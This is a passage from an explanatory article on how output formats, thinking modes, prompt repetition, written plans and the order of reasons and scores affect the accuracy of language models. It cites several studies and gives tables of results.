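Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovers most of the loss. When Haiku first reasoned in ordinary language and then converted its solution to JSON, it scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once. Lee and colleagues got similar results by formatting in a second call to the model, which improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two.

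Lee and colleagues also ran their tests with the models' thinking mode on and off. The table shows how many percentage points a model gained or lost when it had to use a format, averaged over four formats.

| Model | Mathematics: off | Mathematics: on | Logic: off | Logic: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | 0 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | +1 | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1-32B | −5 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
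| OLMo 3-7B | −7 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −10 | −3 | −6 | −1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | 0 | +1 | +8 |

Thinking removed most of the loss, even though the prompt still asked for the format. The models hardly mentioned formatting in their thinking, so they could solve the problem in ordinary text and add the format afterwards.

When a model answers in a structured format without thinking first, part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from having fewer written intermediate results to build on. Of about 110,000 formatted replies, 71% were shorter than the free-text replies to the same questions, typically by more than 100 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer. Conditioning probably contributes too, because a prompt that asks for data may lead the model to write less like someone working through a problem. To separate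 the two effects, researchers would have to keep the reasoning text fixed and change only the format around it.

### Repeating the prompt

A developer can also change what comes before the answer by including the prompt twice in the same input. If a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the names can't attend to the question, because it comes later. In a second copy of the list, every name can attend to the question at the end of the first copy.

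*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repeating the prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition brought a significant gain in 47 of 70 tests and a significant loss in none. With a threshold of *p* < 0.1, chance alone would produce about three or four significant gains and as many losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3% on the 25th-name task, which Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the effect. Gains on multiple-choice tests were smaller, though they were larger when the options came before the question.

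Filling the same space with full stops did not help, so extra positions alone were not enough for these models. In the second copy of the prompt, the model can combine the content of each token with everything in the first copy. That content may matter less for newer models. In Greenblatt's later test, Claude Opus 4.5 gained about as much from counting as from repeated problems.

Repeating only the question may not be enough to improve answers. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that it neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. If a passage comes before the question, the question can already attend to the passage, and repeating the question doesn't let the passage attend to it.

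When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped in only five of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. They suggest this is because models often begin their reasoning by repeating parts of the prompt anyway.

Newer reasoning models copy a lot from their prompts. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of short word sequences in their reasoning that came directly from the prompt. For prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for a Claude model to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. It grew with prompt length and reached 70.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus at 64,000 tokens. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the copying improves the answers.

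Asking a model to reread or restate the question works differently, because the instruction may also make the model reason more carefully. Leviathan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rereading improved reasoning. Separating the effect of the instruction from the effect of the second copy of the question would require testing each alone.

### Plans and outlines

Writing a plan before an answer can help a model account for a requirement it would otherwise miss. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but models often recommend walking. The STAR plan tells the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. In an earlier study by Jo, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0% to 85%, with 20 attempts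 per condition.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 attempts with a short STAR prompt, and in all 100 attempts of a larger check. But when Jo put the same plan into the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics. In one reply, the model first answered "Walk", then worked through the plan and correctly noted that the car had to be at the car wash.

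Jo attributes the contradictory reply to the pressure to give the conclusion first. The explanation fits well, but the two prompts also differed in length, role and many other instructions, and the experiment used a single question with extended thinking switched off. A model with extended thinking could notice the problem before it replies, though Jo did not test this.

An outline could improve a long answer through feedback if later paragraphs use decisions the model wrote in it. It could also work by conditioning, because any list of headings makes an organised essay more likely. The car-wash experiment doesn't distinguish between these two effects. A direct test would compare essays of similar length written after the model's own outline, after an outline for a different question, and after no outline.

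On math problems, writing only a plan probably gives just part of the benefit of written reasoning, because most of that benefit comes from carrying out the plan.

### Reasons before a score

Developers often use one model to grade another's text, and they can ask for the reasons before or after the score. A grader that writes its reasons first can find a mistake and take it into account in the score, while reasons written after "7 out of 10" may only justify that score.

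Whether this improves the score probably depends on what the grader has to judge. To mark a solution to a mathematics problem, the model may have to redo the calculation, and written steps help because it can use earlier results in later steps. Judging overall style may depend on many small cues that the model can weigh in parallel. Order made almost no difference in the painting test, which is closer to judging style but didn't involve grading text.

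Reasons can also make a score worse if they follow an existing bias, as they did in Turpin and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would have to compare the scores from both orders with human experts' scores to find out whether writing reasons first makes a grader more accurate. They would also need a condition with irrelevant text before the score, since a meaningless countdown improved one base model's verdicts in *Score × Decoder*.

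A reasoning model can consider its reasons before it writes either field, so the order of the fields should matter less. It could still matter for texts that seem easy to grade, because some models skip reasoning when a question looks simple.

### Open-ended writing and advice

Essays, stories and most advice have no answer key, so researchers rely on people or other models to judge them. A longer reply can score higher because it covers more or just looks more thorough. If planning or thinking first leads to a longer essay, a higher score doesn't prove that the planning or thinking improved the writing.

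Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge replies to 500 writing tasks. The models wrote either in free text or in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, with thinking off and on. The table gives the quality scores as percentages.

| Model | Free text: off | LaTeX: off | Free text: on | LaTeX: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | 49.9 | 56.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | 37.8 | 54.2 | 42.3 |
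| SmolLM3-3B | 32.4 | 25.6 | 35.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.7 | 56.9 | 71.1 | 63.2 |

Thinking raised the free-text score by more than nine points for GPT-5-nano, by about three for the two smallest models, and not at all for Qwen3-32B. Asking for LaTeX lowered every score. To test whether the markup itself had affected the judging, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the text judged again, but the scores hardly changed. This check doesn't rule out an effect of length, because removing the markup doesn't make a short essay longer.

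Thinking removed the loss caused by the format in mathematics, but not in essay writing. A model can find the result of a mathematics problem while thinking and then copy it into any format, but it composes an essay as it writes, so the format can affect every sentence. Conditioning seems the best explanation, although Lee and colleagues did not test it directly. Writing the essay in free text and then converting it reduced Qwen3-32B's loss from 6.8 points to 0.5, and Qwen3-8B's from 13.7 to 6.1.

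Many people want advice to open with the recommendation, but a model that hasn't reasoned yet may commit to one too early, as in the car-wash reply. Developers can avoid this by letting the model think or write a draft first, then asking for a final version that opens with the recommendation.
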